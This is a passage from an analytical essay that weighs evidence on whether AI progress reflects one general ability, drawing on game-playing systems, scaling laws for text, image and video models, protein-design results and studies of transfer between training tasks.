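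Game-playing methods also became more general in a different order from the one Alexander's forecast suggests, which is Go first, then any board game, then video games. DQN was playing dozens of video games before AlphaGo beat Lee. For several years, the methods that were good at Atari were poor at Go, and the best Go programs could not play Atari at all. MuZero then combined the two approaches. Researchers widened the range of tasks that one procedure could handle by joining separate lines of work.

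### Simple strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

A program can have a superhuman rating and still have a weakness that a beginner would notice. Beginning in 2022, researchers trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does. The opponent played badly by ordinary standards but won most of its games against KataGo. Its best-known strategy is to let KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surround the ring, which KataGo does not react to until the stones are lost.

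An amateur player studied the method and used it, without a computer's help during play, to beat top Go programs in nearly every game. Developers then trained their programs on examples of the attack. This made the attack less effective, but researchers found new variations that worked.

The likely reason is that self-play mostly produces positions that arise from strong play. A person who understands when stones are in danger can apply that understanding to an unfamiliar ring of stones. What KataGo had learned gave the same answers as this understanding in tens of millions of games, but failed on a ring, which its own games hardly ever produced. Success over a huge number of trials is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform when circumstances change, even within a single game with fixed rules.

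### Language models at chess

General-purpose language models are trained broadly and then applied to particular games. DeepMind's Gato could already play many games with one set of weights in 2022, but users of current models can also describe a new game in a prompt and test how well the model plays it.

Language models have improved quickly at chess. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that OpenAI's o3 won the first Game Arena exhibition in August 2025 without losing a game. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard that pits models against one another and against chess programs of known strength, rates o3 at 1334 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, from November 2026, at 2243. Gemini's rating corresponds to roughly 2130 on the international chess federation's scale, the level of a strong club player, but it is based on only 13 games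 and could easily be 200 points too high or too low.

Specialised chess programs are still far ahead of language models. Chessdom rates Stockfish above 3700. Ratings from different lists are not strictly comparable, but with a gap of 1,500 points, the weaker player would expect to score about one point in 5,600 games. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, attributes the difference to method, as Stockfish calculates millions of positions a second, whereas language models rely on recognising patterns. Gemini's written reasoning refers to familiar ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. The models may not choose their moves for the reasons they write down, but they certainly examine far fewer positions than Stockfish.

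OpenAI's models have not improved steadily on the leaderboard:

| Model | Released | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 118 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1430 | 39 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1072 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1148 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 378 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 1587 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 |

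The newer models were rated at their "high" reasoning setting. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct writes out no reasoning, yet it was rated above every later model in the table until GPT-6 Astra, probably because its training text included records of chess games. OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics and programming in the same three years, so chess skill did not simply follow general progress.

The drop at GPT-5.5 deserves less weight. Its rating is below the 400 that the leaderboard assigns to a program making random moves. But *ChessBench* (2026), an analysis of a different chess test by Anthropic's Claude, ranks GPT-5.5 second among the models, with 1119. The leaderboard allows one retry after an illegal move before counting the game as lost, so a strong player that occasionally loses track of the board can get a very low rating.

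*ChessBench* attributes most of language models' weakness at chess to illegal moves. When Claude Opus was given a list of the legal moves, its share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73%. The paper infers from this that models lack an adequate internal representation of the board, and that the cause is their architecture rather than a shortage of data. Results from the latest models make that conclusion hard to accept. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra's first attempt at a move is legal 99.5% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon's is legal 99.8% of the time, yet both still play far below Stockfish.

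Developers can also give a language model a specialised system's skill by building that system into it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, in which a small language model reads the output of a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, then writes a move. Queen is rated 2697. Without the chess network, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games, while the chess network alone is rated 2987. Queen can explain its moves, which Leela cannot, but its strength at chess comes from the chess network. A user who saw only Queen's games might easily take them as evidence of how good language models have become.

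### Video games and unfamiliar games

Until 2026, language models were slow to finish video games that children complete, partly because such games take many hours and a model has to keep track of where it has been. Qué!'s *Claude Fable 5 es tan potente que se ha pasado Pokémon* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed by itself. GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours, using $571 worth of tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Most people need only a few hours to finish Portal.

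A more specialised approach can be quicker. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes a program that picks each action from a list of choices and is not a language model. Its developer says it finished the game in under a week, whereas chatbots had stalled for months. But Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends, so both a narrow system and a general one contributed to the success.

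Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, is an agent built on Gemini that follows instructions in many three-dimensional games. It sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. DeepMind reported that it succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and could carry out tasks in some games it had not trained on. Following an instruction to find wood is easier than finishing a game, but using the same interface for every game removes much of the work of connecting a learner to a new one.

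Walkthroughs for Pokémon and Portal are widely available online, so finishing these games does not show that a model can master something new. Slay the Spire, a card game in which chance changes every attempt, is harder to complete from memory. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that leading models could barely beat it some months earlier, but by October they won over 90% of games at the easiest setting. At the hardest setting, the best won up to 20%.

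The research group Epoch AI has tested learning from practice more directly by having models repeatedly play part of Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience. Their scores stayed roughly flat and well below an expert's.

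That result did not last long. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Epoch AI found that leading models played better on average than the median person and occasionally as well as the best. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, names three later models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, as the first to get substantially better over ten playthroughs. These models need far less practice than MuZero, which took weeks of play even in its more sample-efficient version, but they start with everything they learned in training. What they learn from practice lasts only as long as it stays in their context or notes.

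Unlike AlphaZero, each of these is a single model that plays many games. GPT-6 Astra was also better than its predecessor at both chess and Earthborne Rangers, and the one-ability claim predicts this kind of joint improvement between generations. But developers do not publish full lists of the tasks they train on, and games are convenient for reinforcement learning, so the gains could also come from training on many similar games.

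## Evidence from systems that generate text, images, sound and proteins

Alexander's main example in 2021 was OpenAI's success with text, songs and pictures, which, unlike games, don't come with a score. The technical record largely supports his description. GPT-3 (text), Jukebox (songs), Image GPT (pictures) and DALL-E (pictures from captions) all appeared between April 2020 and January 2021, and each was built around a transformer that predicted the next token. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever co-authored the papers on all four, which fits Alexander's remark that OpenAI had not needed three brilliant teams working in parallel.

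### How a sentence, a picture and a song become tokens

GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 text tokens. The sentence "The cat sat on the mat." becomes seven tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop, and the computer stores each token as its number in the vocabulary.

For Image GPT, engineers shrank each picture to as little as 32 by 32 pixels and replaced every pixel's colour with the nearest of 512 standard colours. Reading a 32-by-32 grid row by row from the top left gives a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Given the top half, the model can complete the picture by predicting the other 512 tokens one at a time.

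One token per pixel is too many for larger pictures, since a picture of 256 by 256 pixels would need 65,536 tokens. DALL-E used a separate network, trained in advance, to summarise each patch of 8 by 8 pixels as one of 8,192 codes, which reduces the picture to 1,024 tokens. A matching decoder turns the codes back into pixels. The caption comes first in the sequence, and the model generates the picture by continuing that sequence, just as it would continue a text.

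Digital music usually consists of 44,100 measurements of the sound wave per second. Jukebox's encoder turned each run of 128 measurements into a list of numbers, then replaced that list with the nearest of 2,048 learned lists, so a ten-second clip of 441,000 measurements became about 3,450 tokens. This coding loses a lot of detail, so OpenAI trained two more transformers to put it back.

Once the material is in this form, training minimises the same sum of −log *p* as language pre-training. The four systems therefore used much the same learner, but they differed in how they converted material into and out of this form. Researchers had to design a compressor for each medium, and Jukebox also relied on labels for artist, genre and lyrics.

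Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* cited GPT-3, Jukebox and Image GPT as support for the radical theory that intelligence is simple learning algorithms applied to diverse experience on an enormous scale. A few successes with one approach are weak evidence for such a broad claim. OpenAI published a more systematic test in October 2020.

### The same curve in different media

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes on about 100 million web pictures, 100 hours of video clips, pictures paired with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. For text they used earlier results, including GPT-3's. They did not test sound. They included mathematics because solving an equation means following an exact procedure, whereas a picture has many plausible continuations.

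In every medium, the loss followed a power law plus a constant:

*L* = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + (*x*<sub>0</sub> / *x*)<sup>α</sup>

Here *x* is the number of weights or the amount of computation, and *x*<sub>0</sub> and α are constants fitted to each kind of data. *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the unavoidable loss, like *E* in the Chinchilla formula, and the second term is the reducible loss, which a better model can remove. The exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks, so ten times as much computation multiplies it by 10<sup>−α</sup>.

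| Data | α for computation | Fall in reducible loss from ten times the computation | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 35% | 0.64 |
| Pictures, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.14 | 28% | 0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 32% | 0.69 |
| Text | 0.048 | 10% of the whole loss | 0.73 |

The figure for text understates the improvement, because Henighan and colleagues could not estimate how much of the loss was unavoidable. But the other rows also differ widely. The two rows for pictures differ even though they use the same photographs, so the rate of progress depends on how engineers present the data as well as on the medium.

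The exponents in the last column vary much less. They are about 0.7 for every medium, which means that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about five times larger. Henighan and colleagues had not expected this agreement. It may partly reflect a flaw in the method they used for every medium, since the Chinchilla researchers later found an exponent of about 0.5 for text.

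Engineers had to change surprisingly little between media. The models for mathematics, pictures and video were essentially identical except for the length of the sequences. The best language models were about ten times wider, relative to their depth, than the best models for other data. A single model for turning text into pictures and pictures into text did poorly, so the researchers trained a separate model for each direction and gave errors on pictures nine times the weight of errors on text.

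This is among the strongest evidence for one general learning algorithm, because pixels and algebra have little in common and nobody redesigned the network to suit them. The pattern also held for the individual pictures the researchers tracked, nearly all of which became more predictable along a similar curve as the models grew.

The power-law shape of the curve is weaker evidence for a single general algorithm than the unchanged design is. Other researchers had already found predictable scaling trends with many different architectures, so a power law does not show which algorithm produced it. It may come from something most learning algorithms share, or from the structure of natural data.

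Henighan and colleagues also showed that two of their own trends cannot both continue forever. One predicts the loss from the amount of computation, and the other gives the lowest loss possible with a given amount of data. A developer who follows their advice puts most new computation into larger models, so the amount of training data grows slowly. Eventually the first trend would predict a lower loss than the second allows, so at least one of them has to bend before that point.

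### Why a falling loss is not a growing general ability

Each curve describes a separate family of models. A larger picture model predicted pictures better, but this did nothing for the mathematics models.

A loss also measures only what a model has yet to learn about one collection of data, and a model can learn almost all there is to learn from some collections without coming near AGI. Predicting the 8 × 8 thumbnails has an unavoidable loss of about 600 units per picture, and models with about a billion weights came within a few units of it.

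Even within one medium, loss can be a poor measure of skill. Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to name the object in a photograph. Larger models kept getting better at this well past the size at which their loss at predicting pixels had almost stopped falling. The last small reductions in loss apparently reflected much of what a model must learn to recognise objects.

Loss can also fall quickly while another measure hardly changes. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) describes an image generator that predicts a coarse version of the whole image, then finer ones. Across models of 18 million to 2 billion weights, its fitted curves imply that ten times the computation cuts the loss at the finest scale by 26%, but the average share of wrong tokens by only 2.5%. Loss falls when the model gives the right token a higher probability, even if it still ranks another token first.

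The mathematics results are more favourable to the single-line view. Henighan and colleagues tested their models on problems harder than any in the training data, and models with the same training loss did about equally well, whatever their size. Within mathematics, then, training loss predicted how well models generalised to harder problems quite well.

Gwern similarly noticed in 2020 that one could not infer GPT-3's humour or creative range from its raw scores on standard language tests. A forecaster can extend a loss curve with some confidence, but needs separate evidence to predict what a model will be able to do at each loss.

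### Diffusion, a different objective

Soon after Alexander wrote, the leading image generators switched from predicting tokens to diffusion. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 (April 2022) and Stable Diffusion (August 2022) both used it, as did the best-known video generators later.

In training, the computer mixes each pixel with random noise:

noisy value = *a* × original + *b* × noise, where *a*² + *b*² = 1.

The network takes the noisy picture as input and estimates the noise, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the noise is −1, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6. The noisy value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network estimates the noise as −0.7, the loss is (−1 + 0.7)² = 0.09. Removing the estimated noise gives (−0.2 + 0.42) / 0.8 = 0.275 for the original pixel, which is too dark but much closer to 0.5 than −0.2 was. Training repeats this with noise levels from slight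 to total.

Diffusion suits pictures partly because it works on the whole picture at once, and a picture, unlike a sentence, has no natural order. Henighan and colleagues had found signs that a fixed order suits pictures less well. In text and video, prediction improved steadily as the model saw more of the sequence, but in pictures it was worst for the first pixels and near the centre.

How serious an exception this is depends on what counts as the learner. Diffusion models still learn by gradient descent from huge collections of web data, and many of them are transformers. Their objective is also related to the old one. With suitable weights on the different noise levels, the diffusion loss is an upper bound on −log *p* for the whole picture, so lowering it also pushes the network to give real pictures a high probability. Diffusion can also generate text, as Google DeepMind showed in May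 2025 with an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion.

However, Alexander's phrase "figured out how to direct it" seems too casual. Training on more pictures with GPT-3's objective would probably have worked eventually, but researchers got better pictures sooner by inventing another objective. Someone extrapolating from Image GPT alone would not have predicted the method that brought AI pictures to the public.

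The two approaches have partly converged again since 2024. Meta's Chameleon used one transformer to predict both text and image tokens. Meta's Transfusion trained one transformer to predict text tokens and remove noise from images. In March 2025, OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT that was part of GPT-4o and, unlike DALL-E 2 and 3, predicted tokens. Such models use the same weights for text and images, but that alone does not show whether learning one helps with the other.

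### Video models and tasks nobody trained them for

Language models became general-purpose when users found that a prompt could replace training for a new task. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, asked whether the same was happening with video models. They gave Google's generator Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the resulting eight-second video solved the task. For instance, they showed it a maze and asked for a video of a red circle sliding along the path to a green one.

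They generated 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured. Veo 3 could outline objects, remove blur, show which objects float and solve simple visual puzzles, often unreliably. The measured tasks compare it with Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier, and with other systems:

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges, best of ten attempts | 0.77 | Best specialised system: 0.90 |
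| Separating objects, best of ten attempts | 0.74 | Google's picture model Nano Banana: 0.73 |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture, within ten attempts | up to 93% | Veo 2: about chance |
| Solving a 5 × 5 maze, within ten attempts | 78% | Veo 2: 14% |
| Visual analogies involving reflection or rotation | below chance | Veo 2: below chance |

The scores depend heavily on allowing ten attempts. A model that solved every maze 14% of the time would solve 78% of them at least once in ten independent attempts. By the same calculation, Veo 2's score corresponds to a success rate of 1.5% per attempt. The improvement is large, but Veo 3 would be much less impressive to a user who needed a correct answer the first time.

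Results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the task was to complete symmetrical patterns, the gap between the best and worst prompts was 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random ones. Veo 3 separated objects better against a green background than a white one, possibly because its training videos included many green screens. A language model rewrites each prompt before the video generator receives it, so some solutions, such as those to Sudoku puzzles, probably came from the language model. But Wiedemer and colleagues found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes or symmetry puzzles from the picture.

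"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" predicts that video models will replace most specialised vision systems, as language models replaced most specialised language systems. The paper comes from the company that makes Veo and extrapolates from only two versions of the model, but the comparison with language is useful. Of the basic vision tasks it tested, video generators are explicitly trained only to remove noise, which is a standard diffusion objective. If broad skills can emerge from diffusion as they did from predicting text, next-token prediction is not essential. Large generative models trained on varied data may be enough, which makes the shared recipe broader but also vaguer than OpenAI's systems of 2020 suggested.

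The maze results support the one-ability claim less. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes drawn in text characters, but fell behind on 9 × 9 mazes and struggled with mazes shown as pictures. Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed every irregular one. The ranking changed with the form of the maze, although every maze required finding a path.

### Proteins as a test case

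Proteins are a harder test than essays or photographs, which are plentiful on the web, because knowledge of proteins comes from laboratories. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the folded shapes of proteins with unprecedented accuracy in 2020. Its designers built in several facts about proteins, so it was far from a generic learner. It compares a protein with related ones from other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded shape. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions and updates the entries in groups of three, because the distances between three points constrain one another. Its final stage gives the same shape whichever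 way the protein is turned.

Later systems needed less protein-specific design. AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced the final stage with diffusion and dropped the built-in rule about rotation. Apple's SimpleFold (2025) went much further. It uses ordinary transformer blocks with up to 3 billion weights, has no table of pairs, and takes no related proteins as input. Its training method is closely related to diffusion. It came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy on standard tests.

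This looks like a case of Sutton's bitter lesson, except that much of the biological knowledge that engineers removed from the network's design came back through the data. SimpleFold trained on about 9 million protein structures, most of them predicted by earlier systems, including AlphaFold 2. It also started from the output of a separate model that had learned from protein sequences. SimpleFold therefore shows that a general design can represent how proteins fold, but doesn't show that such a design could have solved the problem first.

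OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-4b micro, a small GPT-type model trained on proteins. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* reports that the protein models improved predictably with more parameters and data, as language models do. It also cautions that computer tests often poorly predict how useful protein models will be in the laboratory.

General-purpose models entered the field in 2026, and readers can easily credit them with work done by specialised models. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 14 of 15 targets. Between about 22% and 35% of the designs worked. But Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, points out that Claude did this by running specialised protein models, following a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how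 to conduct a design campaign. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, attributes the high success rate mainly to one of those models, ESMFold2, which scored the candidate designs. The people who wrote the prompt had specified that Claude should use it. Much of the skill therefore came from a specialised model within the system, as it did in the chess system Queen.

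OpenAI's experiment that November is better evidence of generality, although fewer of its designs worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 worked out three-dimensional shapes for small binders, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of the candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. All five targets had at least one success, but oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 successes for one target and only one for another.

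The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes, reported a success rate of 19%. The targets differed, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. The two models' roles are comparable, because RFdiffusion also relied on other specialised models for sequences and selection. In this experiment, GPT-6.2 took over one of the three steps and did it well enough to produce working proteins.

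In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself. It redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound their target. This is easier than inventing a binder, but the general model did the work that specialists had done in the first experiment. 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026) notes that the GPT-6 models still depended on specialised models to screen candidates, including ESMFold2, which Wilke credits for Claude's success.

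General models sometimes beat specialised ones on computer tests. An internal OpenAI model succeeded on 43.7% of the designs in a benchmark that requires building a protein around a fixed fragment. RFdiffusion succeeded on 27.8%, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower than that. At predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, GPT-6.2 scored about 93% and the specialised DiffDock-L 50%. Memorised answers may have inflated some of these scores. OpenAI had also collected protein data for GPT-4b micro, and if it trained GPT-6 on similar material, the results depend less on general reasoning than they appear to.

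The GPT-6 models remain weak at predicting a protein's whole shape from its sequence, the task DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 to do. This suggests that protein skills, like chess and poker skills, advance at different rates even within one model, because a model that could design new proteins by reasoning from general scientific knowledge might be expected to predict their shapes too.

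## Whether training on one task improves others

GPT-6.2's skill at designing proteins could come from general reasoning or from training on protein data. A finished model's scores don't show which part of its training produced them, but researchers can vary the training of smaller models and see how their scores change.

Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. To measure it, researchers train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one copy also trains on task A. They then test both copies on task B. If the copy trained on A scores 66% on B and the other scores 60%, transfer is positive six percentage points. Transfer is zero if the scores are equal and negative if the copy trained on A scores lower.

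If AI progress were mainly growth in one general ability, practice at almost any demanding task should improve performance at many others.

The measured effect of task A on task B depends on whether A's training data are added to B's or replace some of them. Ma and colleagues' Go experiment added Go positions without removing other data, and transfer to mathematics and science was close to zero. If each position had replaced a mathematics problem, the mathematics score might have fallen even if Go had taught the model something useful.

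### One agent for hundreds of tasks

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) describe Gato, the DeepMind system that could play many games with one set of weights. They trained a transformer with 1.2 billion weights on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling simulated robots and a real robot arm, captioning images and holding conversations. They converted the data from these tasks into sequences of tokens, and the network learned to predict the words and actions in them. They directed Gato to a task by starting the sequence with a recorded demonstration of that task.

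Gato scored at least halfway between random and expert performance on more than 450 of the tasks. Most of the experts for the control tasks were specialised agents trained separately with other learning algorithms, and Gato imitated recordings of them. These results therefore show that one set of weights can hold hundreds of skills, but not that learning one skill helped Gato learn another.

Training on many tasks seems to have hurt Gato's performance on Atari games. Gato beat the average human at 23 games, while a network of about the same size trained only on Atari did so at 44. But only about a fifth of Gato's training sequences came from Atari, so it may have done worse simply because it had less Atari training.

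Reed and colleagues measured transfer directly by keeping four tasks out of the training data. They pre-trained smaller versions of Gato on different collections, gave each a limited number of demonstrations of a new task, and compared them with a network that started from random weights.

| New task | Effect of pre-training on all the other data | Effect of pre-training on text and images only |
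|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart | Positive | Zero |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Positive | Negative |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Positive | Positive |
| Boxing on the Atari | Negative | Negative |

In the first two tasks, pre-training on everything worked best, followed by pre-training only on the same family of tasks. In the apple task the two worked equally well, so adding other environments didn't help. Reed and colleagues suggest that photographs helped with the apple task because its 3D world looks fairly natural, and that no pre-training helped with boxing because its graphics look unlike the rest of the data. A general ability to pursue goals should not depend so much on what the screen looks like.

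Training on one task can greatly improve performance on a similar one. Reed and colleagues trained Gato on data that included a robot arm stacking red blocks on blue ones, then fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green. It succeeded at the new task 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained on that task from scratch. Some of this difference may come from simulated demonstrations of the new task, which they added to Gato's fine-tuning data.

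Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, found a more consistent benefit within Atari. They trained one network on recordings of 41 games. Its scores averaged 126% of human level, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the games, while scores in the recordings averaged 101%. Networks trained on a single game still did best. The team then fine-tuned pre-trained networks on five new games, using 1% of the data available for each. Every pre-training method they tried beat training from scratch on the same 1%.

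The benefit depended on the learning algorithm, however. Larger versions of Lee and colleagues' transformer adapted better to new games, but larger networks trained with an older method did sharply worse. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Text, speech and images in one network

Gato's mixed results may partly reflect its size, which DeepMind limited so that the model could control a robot in real time. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* that tasks can interfere with each other in a small network and help each other in a large one. They ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, code and descriptions of molecules, using models with 8 million to 30 billion weights.

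They compared a model trained on two kinds of data with two separate models of the same size, each trained on one kind. The joint model saw as many tokens of each kind as the separate models did. If it did worse on average than the separate models, the two kinds of data were in competition. If it did better, there was synergy. Their formula for the joint model's loss is

*L*<sub>joint</sub> = average of the separate losses − *C* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

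where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the amount of data. *C* is the most the model can gain from what the two kinds of data have in common. The last two terms are the cost of making one network learn both, which shrinks as the network and the data grow.

Suppose the separate losses average 2.80 and *C* is 0.10. In a small model where sharing adds 0.15 to the loss, the joint loss is 2.80 − 0.10 + 0.15 = 2.85, so training on both kinds of data together does worse than training on each separately. In a larger model where sharing adds only 0.04, the joint loss is 2.74, so training on both together does better.

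For speech and text, Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that the joint model that could match separate models with the least compute would have about 28 billion weights and train on 45 billion tokens. They then trained a joint model with 30 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than the separate models. Researchers had seen a similar pattern with languages, where adding more languages made a small model worse but hurt larger models less.

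This supports the case for general models, because negative transfer in a small experiment may disappear in a leading model. But speech and text are two forms of the same language, so they have an unusual amount in common. The formula also limits the benefit one kind of data can bring to another to at most *C*, however large the model becomes. If two kinds of data have nothing in common, *C* is zero and training on both never beats training on each separately.

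*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a study of 457 image-text models that also hints at a threshold, but the paper notes that several studies added text when they changed the mixture, so their results cannot separate the effect of the mixture from the effect of more data. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) estimates transfer separately in each direction, since images might help with text more than text helps with images.

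### From mathematics to other kinds of reasoning

For language models, researchers usually ask whether training on mathematics improves anything else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not transferred their gains to other fields. Those that had were usually trained with reinforcement learning rather than by imitation.

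Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of one pre-trained model, Qwen3-14B, on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, and another learned through GRPO, with a reward for correct final answers. The table gives average scores on four tests in each group.

| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
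|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

"Other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medicine. The last column includes conversation, common sense and following instructions. Both methods greatly improved mathematics, but imitation badly damaged the skills in the last column. Imitation cut the share of instructions the model followed correctly from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning left it nearly unchanged at 70.0%.

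These averages probably exaggerate the positive transfer. On the planning test, both training methods raised the original model's score from 10.7 to more than 65. Most of that gain may have come from the model learning to give answers in the expected form. The original model also scored very low on one of the conversation tests. Without these two tests, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average by 26 points on mathematics, 9.5 points on other reasoning and 4 points on tasks needing little reasoning. So transfer was positive but shrank quickly as tasks became less like mathematics.

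Huan and colleagues compared the network's internal activity and word choices before and after training to find out why the two methods differed. Reinforcement learning changed both much less than imitation did. The words whose probabilities it changed most included connectives such as "But" and "So", which a model uses to check or extend an argument. Imitation also changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the problem. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so it can improve without adopting another model's way of writing.

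One experiment raises doubts about whether such training teaches mathematics at all. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts each, using the same learning algorithm but varying the prompts and the source of the reward. One copy practised competition mathematics, and a program checked its answers. Another practised open-ended conversation and got its scores from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

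| Test | Before training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Harder mathematics (AIME) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the training problems included almost no programming. Training on conversation raised the mathematics score nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Yin and colleagues found that most of the improvement on MATH500 came from fewer reasoning errors rather than better-presented answers. The science results are less informative because the test has only 198 questions, so a gap of five or six points could be chance.

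Supporters of the one-ability claim can cite this as a case where practice at one task improved quite different ones. But 5,000 conversations can hardly have taught the model much mathematics, and most of the gains on mathematics and programming appeared with only 1,000 prompts. The training more likely made the model better at using skills it already had from pre-training. That would also explain why reinforcement learning alone did not make reasoning models competent at Go, since pre-training had given them much less skill at Go than at mathematics and code.

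Training on conversation improved mathematics and programming about as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved conversation less than half as much as training on conversation did. Developers who train mainly on problems with checkable answers can therefore expect broad gains, but smaller ones in work they can't check.

### Amodei's breadth argument

Amodei thinks transfer of this kind will grow as developers train on more varied tasks. In Patel's interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei based this on the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when OpenAI went from training on literary text to training on a broad sample of the web.

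He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course. Developers began with narrow tasks such as mathematics contests, moved on to code, and are now adding many others. He called it "a red herring" to treat reinforcement learning as different from pre-training in this respect. If he is wrong, he expects it will be because skills learned on tasks with checkable answers transfer only partly to tasks without them.

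GPT-2 was also more than ten times the size of GPT-1 and trained on much more text, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of breadth. Yin and colleagues came closer to isolating it. When they replaced the mathematics problems with checkable questions from many subjects, the programming score rose only from 82.9 to 84.2 and the conversation score from 29.9 to 35.1. Another model, trained on 46 times as many of these questions, scored 30.3 on conversation. The conversation score improved far more when they changed the kind of task and the reward.

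Training on varied subjects may therefore not be enough, and developers may also need to reward varied kinds of work. This is consistent with Amodei's argument, since he describes adding many new kinds of tasks. His prediction also concerns much larger models and training runs than these, which may matter because speech and text began to help each other only above a certain model size.

### Sutskever's two students

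Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is more doubtful. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem.

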